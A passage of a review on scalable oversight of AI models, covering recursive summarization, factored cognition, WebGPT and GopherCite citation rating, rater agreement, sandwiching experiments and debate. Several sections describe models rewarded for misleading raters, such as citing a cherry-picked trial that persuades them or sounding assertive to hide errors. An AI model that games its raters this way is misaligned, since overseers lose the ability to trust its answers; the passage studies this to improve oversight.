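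A member of the project wrote in the *Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* discussion that it was mainly "a first experiment in doing recursive oversight", and that the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated decompositions. In one example from the discussion, if a character in chapter two is missing from the summary of chapter one, the model could ask who this person is and get an answer from a model that has read chapter one.

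### Ought's experiments with people

The research organization Ought had been testing with human participants whether ordinary tasks can be split up. In this approach, which Ought called factored cognition, many people solve a complex problem together although each sees only a small part of it.

An early test with input from Ought, described by Goldhaber and Evans in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, used programming puzzles. In late 2018, 103 volunteers worked on them in ten-minute turns, each continuing from the previous person's notes and code. They started 40 puzzles and solved four. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end of a chain of 41 people, none of whom had long enough to find it.

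This result is less damning than it sounds, because the volunteers spent only 48 hours in total, or 72 minutes per puzzle, and a single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each. They left most of the puzzles unfinished. They were also new to this way of working, and Goldhaber didn't think the experiment provided much evidence about the larger question.

By October 2019, according to its *What we do and why* (2019), Ought had moved from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of work, which is closer to what raters do. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested this approach on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then defended the claim with a few smaller claims, each backed by short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against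 them. Each judge saw one step of this argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When the full argument was split among judges, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But Ought had picked the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the data, and with other reasonable cut-offs accuracy fell to 59% or 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. Arguments with an extra layer of smaller claims did not clearly do better than arguments without one, although the approach depends on extra layers making harder questions manageable.

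Some of the mistakes resemble the marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*. One false claim, that a film was about high-school activists, was supported by quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". Anyone who read the whole review could tell that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence was scattered and no quotation of 200 characters could show it.

These reviews were about a page long, so a judge could have read one in a few minutes. Splitting up the evaluation lost information that was easy to see in the whole text, which is a bad sign for harder tasks. The result isn't conclusive, because the experiment was small, the arguments were at most two layers deep, and the second expert could reply only with quotations, not an explanation. Language models have had more success with a related method. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness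 of Model-Generated Reasoning*, models that answered a question by breaking it into smaller ones performed well, and their written steps reflected more accurately how they had reached the answer. However, the researchers already knew the answers to those questions.

### Models that can read the whole book

Models no longer need a tree of summaries for most books. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, gave 25 classics to two models that could each take in about a million tokens, enough for all of *The Count of Monte Cristo* in one prompt. Summaries written from the full text were usually more complete than summaries written from memory, though for a few books, including *Ulysses*, the summaries from memory were often better. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, found that most of the nine models they tested gave more weight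 to the endings of novels than human summarizers did. OpenAI's 2021 model had leaned towards the beginnings. Merging summaries of smaller parts is still a standard method for books that exceed a model's limit, as in *BookAsSumQA* (2025).

A model that can take in a whole novel at once no longer needs the task decomposed, but raters still do, because they read no faster than they did in 2021. Summarizing the book in one pass also leaves them without the intermediate summaries that let a person trace a mistake back to a passage. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of whether models can detect invented content in summaries of novels, still cites the cost of human labeling as an obstacle. AI models produced and labeled most of its faulty summaries, and two people checked 204 of them against the books.

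## Factual claims raters could not check

A rater who doubts a book summary can check the book, but someone rating an answer to an open question, such as who invented fortune cookies, has no single text to check. They can rely on what they already know or search for sources, which they may not be able to evaluate. In 2021 OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by changing what it asked raters.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web, collect quotations and write a paragraph-length answer that cites them. Nearly all the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters had to decide whether the quoted sources supported an answer, not whether the answer was true.

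### From truth to support

One question was why society decided that certain words were "bad". The model answered that such words tend to be about things people avoid discussing in public, such as bathroom functions, and cited a page from Vermont Public Radio.

In the full procedure, a rater read an answer and its quotations, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked each claim for relevance and how well the sources supported it. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. After doing the same for a second answer, the rater compared the two on points such as unsupported information and coherence, then chose the better one overall. The instructions put unsupported information first, ahead of whether the answer addressed the question.

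For most of the project, raters had to complete every step on only a tenth of the comparisons. On the rest, they only had to say which answer they preferred overall. Training used only the overall choices, so the detailed steps could affect the model only by changing which answer a rater preferred.

Nakano and colleagues gave three reasons for the change. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, so it is much easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. Unambiguous instructions are also easier to write for judging support, which should make raters agree more often. Finally, readers of the answers can follow up the sources themselves.

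Comparisons were still slow, taking about ten minutes each on average, so the 21,500 that the team collected took roughly 3,600 hours. The project's 56 contractors were mostly graduates, worked for hourly pay and had passed a paid trial. They agreed with the researchers 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one of the two people called a tie. That is about as consistent as OpenAI's raters had been on summaries of short Reddit posts, which is respectable for a harder task. But the team reported no agreement rate for raters who judged truth directly, so its claim that references improve agreement remains untested.

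Raters preferred the model's best answers to those of people using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit test, the researchers removed the citations, hired new contractors and told them to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. The researchers trusted this result less, partly because checking an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. They had also found that raters struggled to spot subtle fabrications.

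References mainly save raters search time. They are much less help to a rater who doesn't know which sources to believe. The researchers had to write rules for judging sources, and they described those rules as difficult judgement calls that not everyone would accept.

### What a genuine quotation can hide

Nakano and colleagues acknowledge their procedure's main weakness, which is that it rewards a model for citing whatever raters will find convincing, even when the citations misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

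Suppose a herbal supplement does nothing to prevent colds. Twenty trials have tested it, and in one, the people who took it happened to catch fewer colds. When asked whether the supplement works, the model answers yes and quotes that trial's result word for word from a medical journal. The rater sees that the claim matches a trustworthy source and correctly marks it as supported, but isn't shown the other nineteen trials. A competing answer that describes the evidence as weak and cites a general health website could easily lose.

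Selecting for high reward makes this worse. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one its reward model scored highest. If 5% of its answers quote the misleading trial, and the reward model likes those best, the chance that at least one of them is among the 64 is

$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 0.96$$

An answer that the model would give one time in twenty becomes the one it gives almost every time.

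A layperson with an hour to spare might catch this error by looking for a review of all the trials, but a rater who judges only the quotations on the screen won't, however long they spend. Nakano and colleagues suggested using debate, so that a second model could find the evidence against a claim.

The WebGPT paper also reported early signs of the problem in the model's tendency to accept whatever a question took for granted. A small test used sceptical, neutral and affirming questions about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions. The affirming questions, such as "When did the Chinese invent fortune cookies?", seemed to draw inaccurate answers more often, although the sample was too small to be sure.

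### Supported and false

DeepMind's GopherCite, released a few months later, gives a better measure of the gap between support and truth. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained a model to answer with a short claim and one quotation from a page found through Google. Software ensured that the quotation matched the page exactly.

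Raters judged whether the claim was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether the quotation was enough to convince them it was true. They were not allowed to search for anything else, and the interface hid the page's address. Some instructions told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. For its training data, the team used only raters who had matched the researchers' judgements at least 85% of the time on a trial set. In the first round, 24 of 100 candidates passed.

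Raters found GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five". Answers and passages chosen by people scored 83.5% on the factual questions. When the model declined the 30% of questions where its reward scores were lowest, its results rose above 90% on the factual questions and above 80% on the "Explain Like I'm Five" questions.

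The researchers then tried TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. In a separate check, raters compared the same answers with the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers and judged only 22.4% truthful. So raters judged at least 36.9% of the answers plausible and supported in the first check but false in the second.

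When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for instance, the model replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters accepted the answer because the task hadn't asked them to judge whether it was true. Their comments suggest they knew such answers weren't literally true, so the problem wasn't a lack of knowledge or search time. The task also made the true answer hard to give, because few web pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings.

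WebGPT did much better on TruthfulQA than Menick and colleagues' model, with 75% of its answers true. WebGPT's raters had judged how trustworthy each source was, while Menick and colleagues did nothing specific about unreliable pages. This may explain part of the difference, but WebGPT could also run several searches and read more widely before answering.

### Assistants without sources

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of training assistants to handle almost any request. The companies' raters usually had no quotations to check answers against.

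For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They used a screening test to select people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. When criteria conflicted, the team put helpfulness first during training but asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because those were what it really cared about.

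The InstructGPT team measured truthfulness mostly where checking was easy. On tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The raters had the text in front of them, so this improvement is weak evidence of greater truthfulness on questions without a source text. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers to TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, which is better evidence that the training helped, though only on one kind of question.

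InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the test wasn't needed for consistent ratings.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic chose raters by their writing, guessing that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its replies. The researchers told these crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to choose the more helpful and honest response. As the researchers expected, the crowdworkers did little fact-checking. They often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking the links.

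Anthropic's researchers agreed with these crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were unrepresentative. The disagreements also include differences of taste as well as errors, since the crowdworkers were largely free to decide what "helpful" meant.

One test question asked how US presidential elections work. One reply admitted to not knowing and suggested Google. The other was a fluent explanation that gave the total number of electors as 270 and the number needed to win as 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward models strongly preferred the fluent reply. The test was hard because people had written both replies and the reward models had trained only on text from language models. Still, if raters value helpfulness and rarely look things up, one would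 expect a reward model trained on their judgments to prefer a detailed answer to an admission of ignorance.

### How raters agree on a false answer

As with the summaries, agreement rates can't reveal an error that raters share, even when the rates are in the seventies. Suppose one answer is confident and false, the other is hesitant and true, and 85% of raters choose the confident one. The chance that two raters agree is

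$$0.85^2 + 0.15^2 \approx 0.745$$

If 85% had chosen the true answer, the result would be exactly the same.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident style hides errors. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers marked each text for seven kinds of error and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked a sample of about 60 texts in each style themselves. The table leaves out replies in which the model refused to answer.

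| Style of the text | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers in the default style, and less than a tenth as many in the assertive style. The researchers checked so few texts in each style that the difference between their rates, 20.3% and 24.6%, could be chance. The crowdworkers' rates come from far more texts, and the rate for the assertive style is half the rate for the default style. Some crowdworkers may have noticed errors that don't appear in the table, because Hosking and colleagues combined several people's answers by taking the most common one.

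These raters had access to the facts but probably not enough time to check them. The job paid £0.60 for a pair of texts, and median earnings across the study's tasks were a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater spent less than three minutes reading two texts and checking both for all seven kinds of error. WebGPT's raters spent about ten minutes on a pair, even though the sources had already been collected for them. The researchers weren't specialists in household products or the week's news either, so their advantage probably came more from care and time than from knowledge.

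A rating of overall quality hides factual errors even more. When Hosking and colleagues asked other crowdworkers for a single score, a factual error lowered it much less than a refusal to answer did. Scores also correlated with how assertive a text sounded (0.68). This doesn't prove that tone raised the scores, since good answers may sound more assertive. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores would learn to favour an assertive tone.

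### Raters with a search engine and an assistant

Google DeepMind has since measured how well ordinary raters check facts when that is their only job. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people recruited online judged 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models and could search the web while doing so. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. An AI system that searched for evidence and took the most common verdict from 50 attempts was right 87.7% of the time. A verdict counted as right if it matched the label from high-quality human raters, so an error that those raters also made would not show up.

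In a later round, raters from the same pool reached 82.7% individually without any help. Jain and colleagues credit practice, but the raters had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour in the first round to an average of 13 across the later experiments. The experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of extra time. Either way, a good part of the original shortfall disappeared without specialists. The study included no specialists for comparison, so we don't know how much of the remaining shortfall would need them.

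The AI system was least accurate where its 50 attempts disagreed most. On the 280 sentences where at most 62% of the attempts gave the same verdict, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data, which probably inflates the result a little.

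They then tested nine ways of helping people with these difficult sentences. Only one clearly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, and was the closest of the nine to WebGPT's method. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when they used the majority vote of raters who had this help for the difficult sentences and the AI's verdicts for the easier ones.

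Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict as well as quotations raised their accuracy from 71% to about 85% when the AI was right. When it was wrong, these raters did significantly worse than raters with no help, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Quotations alone raised accuracy by less when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

But by the later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing everything, including the AI's confidence in its verdict, made raters less accurate than they were on their own. This fits the view that quotations mostly save search time, since they helped people who were new to the task but had little effect on people who had learned to find the evidence themselves. The developers of the AI system in this study had also trained it to find reputable evidence, so its training did not reward misleading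 raters. WebGPT's training rewarded quotations that persuaded raters, and Jain and colleagues did not test how raters cope with a model trained that way.

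## Sandwiching: ordinary participants with an unreliable assistant

Jain and colleagues had a trusted verdict for every sentence, so they could see when an AI assistant had misled their raters. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021), who worked at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, had already proposed a line of research built on experiments like this. Researchers would pick a task that a model can do better than the people supervising it, but where other people can still tell whether it did well.

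### The proposal

Cotra's main example is medical advice. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so it could probably give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but by default it answered like a random internet user. Drawing out the better advice is hard for people with less medical knowledge than the model.

A sandwiching experiment puts the model between two groups of people. If the model gives medical advice, one group is doctors, who know enough to judge it. The others have no medical training, but they supervise the model and can prompt or train it however they like. The doctors score the result at the end but may not help before then. If they did, a good score would only show that experts can supervise the model. In Bowman and colleagues' description, the supervisors may not even consult the medical literature. The supervisors also have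 to decide for themselves when their method is reliable, and the final score shows whether they were right.

Cotra gives several other examples. People who can't program could try to train a coding model as well as software engineers would. People who speak only English could supervise translation into French, perhaps with a dictionary.

The proposal drew on experience with contractors. Cotra treated OpenAI's 2020 summarization project as an easier version of sandwiching, because the raters could still evaluate the model's summaries. Cotra's list of likely components of a successful sandwiching project included training the workers, separating their good judgements from their mistakes, using AI assistance, and splitting up the task.

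A commenter on the post thought people had been failing at this problem for centuries. The commenter's example was a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but not the law, working with a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. The commenter expected an owner with legal training to get a much better contract than the two would together.

### Choosing a task

A follow-up in August 2021 listed four requirements for a sandwiching project. Researchers need a trustworthy way to score the result, and the model must be able to outperform its supervisors. Simple methods, such as training on the supervisors' ratings, must leave room for improvement, preferably because they reward the wrong thing rather than because the model lacks ability. Researchers also need a plausible method to try.

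The follow-up applied this list to a task in which the model reads a whole document and each labeler sees only about 200 tokens of it. The task got five out of five for scoring, since anyone can read the document afterwards, and four for its plan of attack. It got three for the model's advantage, which came from an artificial restriction on the labelers. It got two for room to improve, since a larger model might do better without any new method.

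To find supervisors who know less than the model, researchers can recruit people who lack the relevant knowledge, or recruit people who could do the task and give them too little time or information to do it. The first well-known sandwiching experiment used both methods.

### Ten participants and a chat assistant

Bowman and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, published that experiment in November 2022, some twenty months after Cotra's post. One task used MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions come largely from practice exams and range from high school to professional level. Participants often lacked the knowledge these questions required. The other task used QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for a story that normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

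Surge AI, a data-labeling company, recruited ten people, five for each task. It paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers. Each participant answered 100 questions with an AI assistant and then a different 100 without it. They could not search the web in either condition.

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, using the method of Bai and colleagues. The crowdworkers in that earlier project did little fact-checking, so one would expect an assistant trained this way to make fluent mistakes. Participants could ask it anything. They could also clear its memory of the conversation, which was useful because the assistant tended to stick to a mistake once it had made one.

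The researchers also combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. Each participant chose a confidence level for their answer, and the rest was divided equally among the other three options. The researchers then multiplied the participants' probabilities for each option and took the highest. Under this rule, one person who is 80% sure of an answer outvotes three who are each 42% sure of another:

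$$0.80 \times 0.193^3 \approx 0.0058 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.067 \times 0.42^3 \approx 0.0049$$

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with the assistant, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
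| Participants with the assistant, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The paper's revised version gives the same figures as the original. For the assistant's best result, the researchers had it reason step by step 20 times and kept the reasoning that its reward model scored highest. On MMLU they also showed it five solved examples.

With the assistant's help, the average participant beat the assistant's best result by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat the unaided average by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The size of these gains is uncertain, because a score of 78% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points and because the assisted and unaided conditions used different questions. But the improvement appears on both tasks and is probably too large to be due to chance.

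The bottom row is less reliable than it looks because no experts took part. The 90% for MMLU is the test creators' guess at how a committee of specialists would score. The 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. QuALITY's questions are meant for any college-educated adult fluent in English, so its "experts" are ordinary readers with another 10 to 25 minutes.

On MMLU, voting added nine points for unaided participants but less than three for assisted ones. On QuALITY, it added about one point for unaided participants and nine for assisted ones. With so few questions, any explanation is a guess, but a plausible one is that unaided participants on MMLU knew different facts, which a vote could combine, while assisted participants had all consulted the same model and could have picked up the same false claim. On QuALITY, assisted participants may have found different useful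 passages in the story.

### The two participants left out

The participants' scores in the table come from four of the five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left out one person per task who did far better than the others without any help, scoring 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY. They couldn't rule out cheating, but from their other dealings with these two participants, they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

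Both of these unaided scores are higher than the assisted votes of 78.0% and 86.0%, so one person without an assistant apparently did at least as well as four people with one. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, and the three-point lead on QuALITY could easily be chance.

Including the two raises the unaided averages considerably:

$$\frac{4 \times 57.2 + 84}{5} \approx 62.6 \qquad \frac{4 \times 48.6 + 89}{5} \approx 56.7$$

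Both averages are still below the assistant's best results, but on MMLU the gap shrinks from about eight points to three. The gain from using the assistant would probably shrink too. The published results don't include these two participants' scores with the assistant, but if it made no difference to them, the average gain would fall from 18 points to about 15 on MMLU and from 28 to about 23 on QuALITY.

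The exclusions make sense because sandwiching requires supervisors who lack something the model can provide, and these two apparently didn't. But the researchers decided on the exclusions after seeing the scores. They acknowledge that this creates a selection effect and makes it harder to notice cases where the assistant fails to help.

A laboratory that wants accurate ratings should instead hire these people. It could find them with a screening test if it has some questions with known answers. On a task like timed QuALITY, finding one fast reader may work as well as giving four average readers an AI assistant, and it is much simpler. A fast reader is less useful for questions that no available rater can answer.

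The exclusions also show the problem with calling a whole pool of raters non-expert. All ten came through the same vendor, Surge AI, and nothing in its recruitment process identified these two in advance. Two out of ten is too few to estimate how common such people are, but an average of 57% can describe a group in which nobody scores above 60% or one that includes someone who scores 84%. A laboratory that looks only at the average could mistake the limits of most of its contractors for the limits of human oversight.

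### Where the experiment departed from the design

Cotra had wanted tasks without a clear right answer, such as giving advice, and supervisors who could train the model. Bowman and colleagues instead used multiple-choice questions, so that an answer key could replace the experts. Their participants could only talk to the assistant, not retrain it. The researchers argue that this restriction does little harm, because people who can reliably get correct answers through conversation have already solved much of the problem. Those answers could also serve as training data later.

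Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which was a more serious departure from the original design. The researchers wanted them to learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked, so that they would try a wider range. But a person supervising a model on questions nobody can answer gets no such feedback. That design requires supervisors to work out for themselves when they can trust their method, whereas these participants could check theirs against the correct answers.

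The feedback may not have raised the scores much. Between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average, and only five of the eight participants improved. But this comparison would miss anything they learned from the first few questions. The QuALITY instructions also stated that the assistant would get fewer than three-quarters of the questions right if participants simply asked it for the answer, information a real supervisor may not have.

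It is also unclear whether the assistant met the third criterion on the 2021 list, that its failures should come from training and not from a lack of ability. Better prompting raised its scores by about eight points on both tasks, so it had some knowledge that direct questions failed to draw out. Bowman and colleagues call their prompt comparisons relatively weak evidence that the assistant was misaligned, and rely more on the finding that people got better answers out of it.

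### Confident mistakes

With the assistant, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Their average accuracy was 75% on MMLU, where they were only slightly overconfident, and 77% on QuALITY, where their confidence was about right.

The combined votes were much worse in this respect. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. About 16 of the 22 mistakes on MMLU were made at maximum confidence, as were about 11 of 14 on QuALITY. A laboratory that accepted the most confident answers and sent the rest to a specialist would have missed most of the errors.

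The method of combining answers explains part of this. If four people are each 80% sure of the same answer, multiplying their probabilities and rescaling gives a combined confidence above 99.9%. That would be reasonable if they had reached the answer independently, but they may all have gotten it from the same assistant.

One conversation shows how a careful participant could still go wrong. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and colleagues. The participant asked the assistant about the experiment, cleared the conversation, and asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most. They then cleared it again and asked the same about authoritarian leadership. The assistant rejected both, although authoritarian was correct, so the participant chose democratic leadership.

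Participants recommended asking separate true-or-false questions because this can expose inconsistent answers. The assistant was inconsistent here, putting authoritarian leadership in the middle in one reply and last in the next. But neither reply put it first, and the participant had no way to check.

On QuALITY, participants could check the assistant's answers against the story. They asked the assistant for a quotation and looked for it in the story, or searched for a distinctive phrase from its answer, such as "radium gun". This resembles what WebGPT's raters did with quotations. Participants cleared the conversation only 0.1 times per question on average, compared with 2.0 times on MMLU, partly because they had less time.

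### Checking the assistant or deferring to it

Bowman and colleagues suggested that participants did well on MMLU because they questioned the assistant skilfully. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler explanation: participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers on the rest.

Some arithmetic shows how far this rule could go. Suppose a participant knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the MMLU questions and guesses among four options on the others. An unaided score of 57.2% then implies:

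$$k + (1-k) \times 0.25 = 0.572 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k \approx 0.43$$

If the participant now accepts the assistant's direct answer, right 57.2% of the time, on everything else, the expected score is

$$0.43 + 0.57 \times 0.572 \approx 0.76$$

The actual average on MMLU was 75.4%. On QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72%, but participants scored 76.8%. So deferring could account for the whole MMLU result but not quite all of the QuALITY result, where people could check the text.

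The calculation assumes that people can tell which answers they know, and that the assistant is as accurate on the questions they find hard as on the others. The assistant was probably less accurate on the hard questions, and if so, participants must have gained some accuracy by questioning it. The rule could have produced the MMLU score, but that doesn't prove participants followed it.

Recchia and colleagues also looked at the original conversations and found that participants on MMLU sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. A second dataset from the same researchers showed a larger difference, 3.6 against 5.8. QuALITY showed no such pattern. The longer conversations on wrong answers are only weak evidence that questioning the assistant was useless, because people naturally ask more when a question is hard.

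The distinction matters because deferring selectively helps only while people know things the model doesn't. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the rule above would raise accuracy to about 97%. On questions where the participants know almost nothing, it would give no advantage over the assistant alone.

### More difficult questions, more time and better pay

Recchia and colleagues tested participants on subjects that few of them would know: medicine, contract law, the law of evidence, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people from the recruitment site Prolific each answered four two-option questions with the help of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The researchers gave them the techniques Bowman's participants had found useful and told them that the assistant was usually right. The assistant's direct answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions.

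Participants scored 55% before talking to the assistant and 71% afterwards, but they would have scored 75% by accepting its direct answers. Their questioning caught some mistakes but more often led them away from correct answers. Of the 192 cases where the direct answer was wrong, participants got 72 right, and in 20 of those the assistant had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. To score 71% overall, they must also have got about 100 questions wrong where its direct answer was right.

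Half of the participants first read arguments for both options. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and did better when the assistant was wrong, but the overall difference could be due to chance. Offering a £6 bonus had no clear effect.

By the same arithmetic as before, these participants' score of 55% on two-option questions means they knew only about 10% of the answers, so they would have scored only 77.5% even with perfect selective deference. The result also fits a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues cite. It found that people working with an AI system usually did worse than the system alone when the system was better than they were, but usually did better than either alone when the people were better.

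The Prolific participants had spent a median of seven minutes per question and could not look anything up. In their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 Upwork freelancers who had done well on a trial task, paid them $17.50 per question, and asked for about 20 minutes of web research on each of 48 questions. Everyone first saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4.

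Freelancers with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, so neither group beat the model. Specialists judged that only about 40% of the suggestions on the lists were likely to help. The second wave of participants could also earn $15 for every correct answer, but their scores were still 75% and 74%. Few of them spent more than 20 minutes on a question, although they were free to.

Doing their own research even made participants more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many of the claims in a wrong answer are true, and participants may have counted each claim they confirmed as support for the conclusion. The AI's explanations had also misled the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

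A separate group of ten people answered the questions using web search, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as participants in the main experiment, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of twelve points compared with four to six in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The main groups' scores clustered near GPT-4's 75%. Seeing the model's answer may have raised weaker participants' scores towards that level and lowered stronger participants' scores. The group of ten was small and not randomly assigned, so this hypothesis still needs testing.

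As in the 2022 experiment, calling all the participants non-experts hides many differences among them. Of the 116 people in this study, 16 reported professional experience or advanced study in medicine and 10 in law, though that background did not clearly improve scores in the main experiment. The two best searchers also showed that someone with a browser and 20 minutes could answer many of the questions, so the main groups' performance does not establish a limit on what people can do without the model's help.

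This kind of supervision is expensive too. At $17.50 per question, the 60,000 choices that OpenAI collected for its 2019 summarizer would have cost just over $1 million. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports finding no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated research.

### Newer tasks for sandwiching

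More time lets people answer QuALITY's questions but barely helps with GPQA, a test of 448 science questions written by specialists. *Safetywashing* (2024) quotes the hope of GPQA's creators that the test's difficulty would "enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got only 34% right after an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access, compared with 25% for guessing. Specialists got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions where they later recognized a flaw.

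This gap is much better evidence of missing knowledge than the one on timed QuALITY. But as models improve, it becomes harder to find one that falls inside the gap. GPT-4 scored 39% on the hardest 198 questions when the test came out, and later models have done much better. Once a model outperforms the specialists, researchers can still score it with an answer key, but the specialists no longer provide an upper bound.

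*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) moves sandwiching closer to Cotra's original idea by using a task with no answer key. A user with little software expertise guides a model that writes the requirements for a program, and an expert evaluates the result. The user can't fully specify what they want or reliably check whether the document will produce it. This resembles the commenter's example of the business owner and the lawyer, because the model supplies the technical knowledge and only the user knows what the program is for. The expert's job is also harder than marking an exam, since a technically sound document can still describe a program the user didn't want.

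## Debate judged by people who had not read the story

When the assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment was wrong, nobody else in the conversation had a reason to object. Debate, proposed in 2018, has two sides argue for opposing answers, so each has a reason to object to the other's mistakes. A New York University group that included Bowman had tried debate earlier in 2022 on the same kind of QuALITY story. People wrote the arguments, and the group hoped to train models on them later.

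### Ninety seconds and two arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and defend answers to multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut each question down to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. A writer argued for one of them in at most 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations ("snippets") from the story. Writers earned about $21 an hour, including 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents each time for an incorrect one, since a wrong answer is harder to defend.

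The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had all passed a reading test that 151 of the 400 people who took it failed. They had 90 seconds per question, during which they could search the whole story but not read it through. Judges saw only the story in one condition, the story and the snippets for both answers in another, and the story, snippets and arguments in the last. Clicking a snippet scrolled the story to that passage.

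Snippets raised the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not raise it further. On about half of the questions, the wrong option had fooled most people who skimmed the story, and most people who read all of it had named it the best of the wrong options. Accuracy on those questions was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments. On the remaining questions, accuracy was also highest with snippets and lowest with the story alone.

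Judges earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and found out straight away whether they were right. About one question in ten was an easy attention check. The median judge got 88.9% of these right, so most were paying attention.

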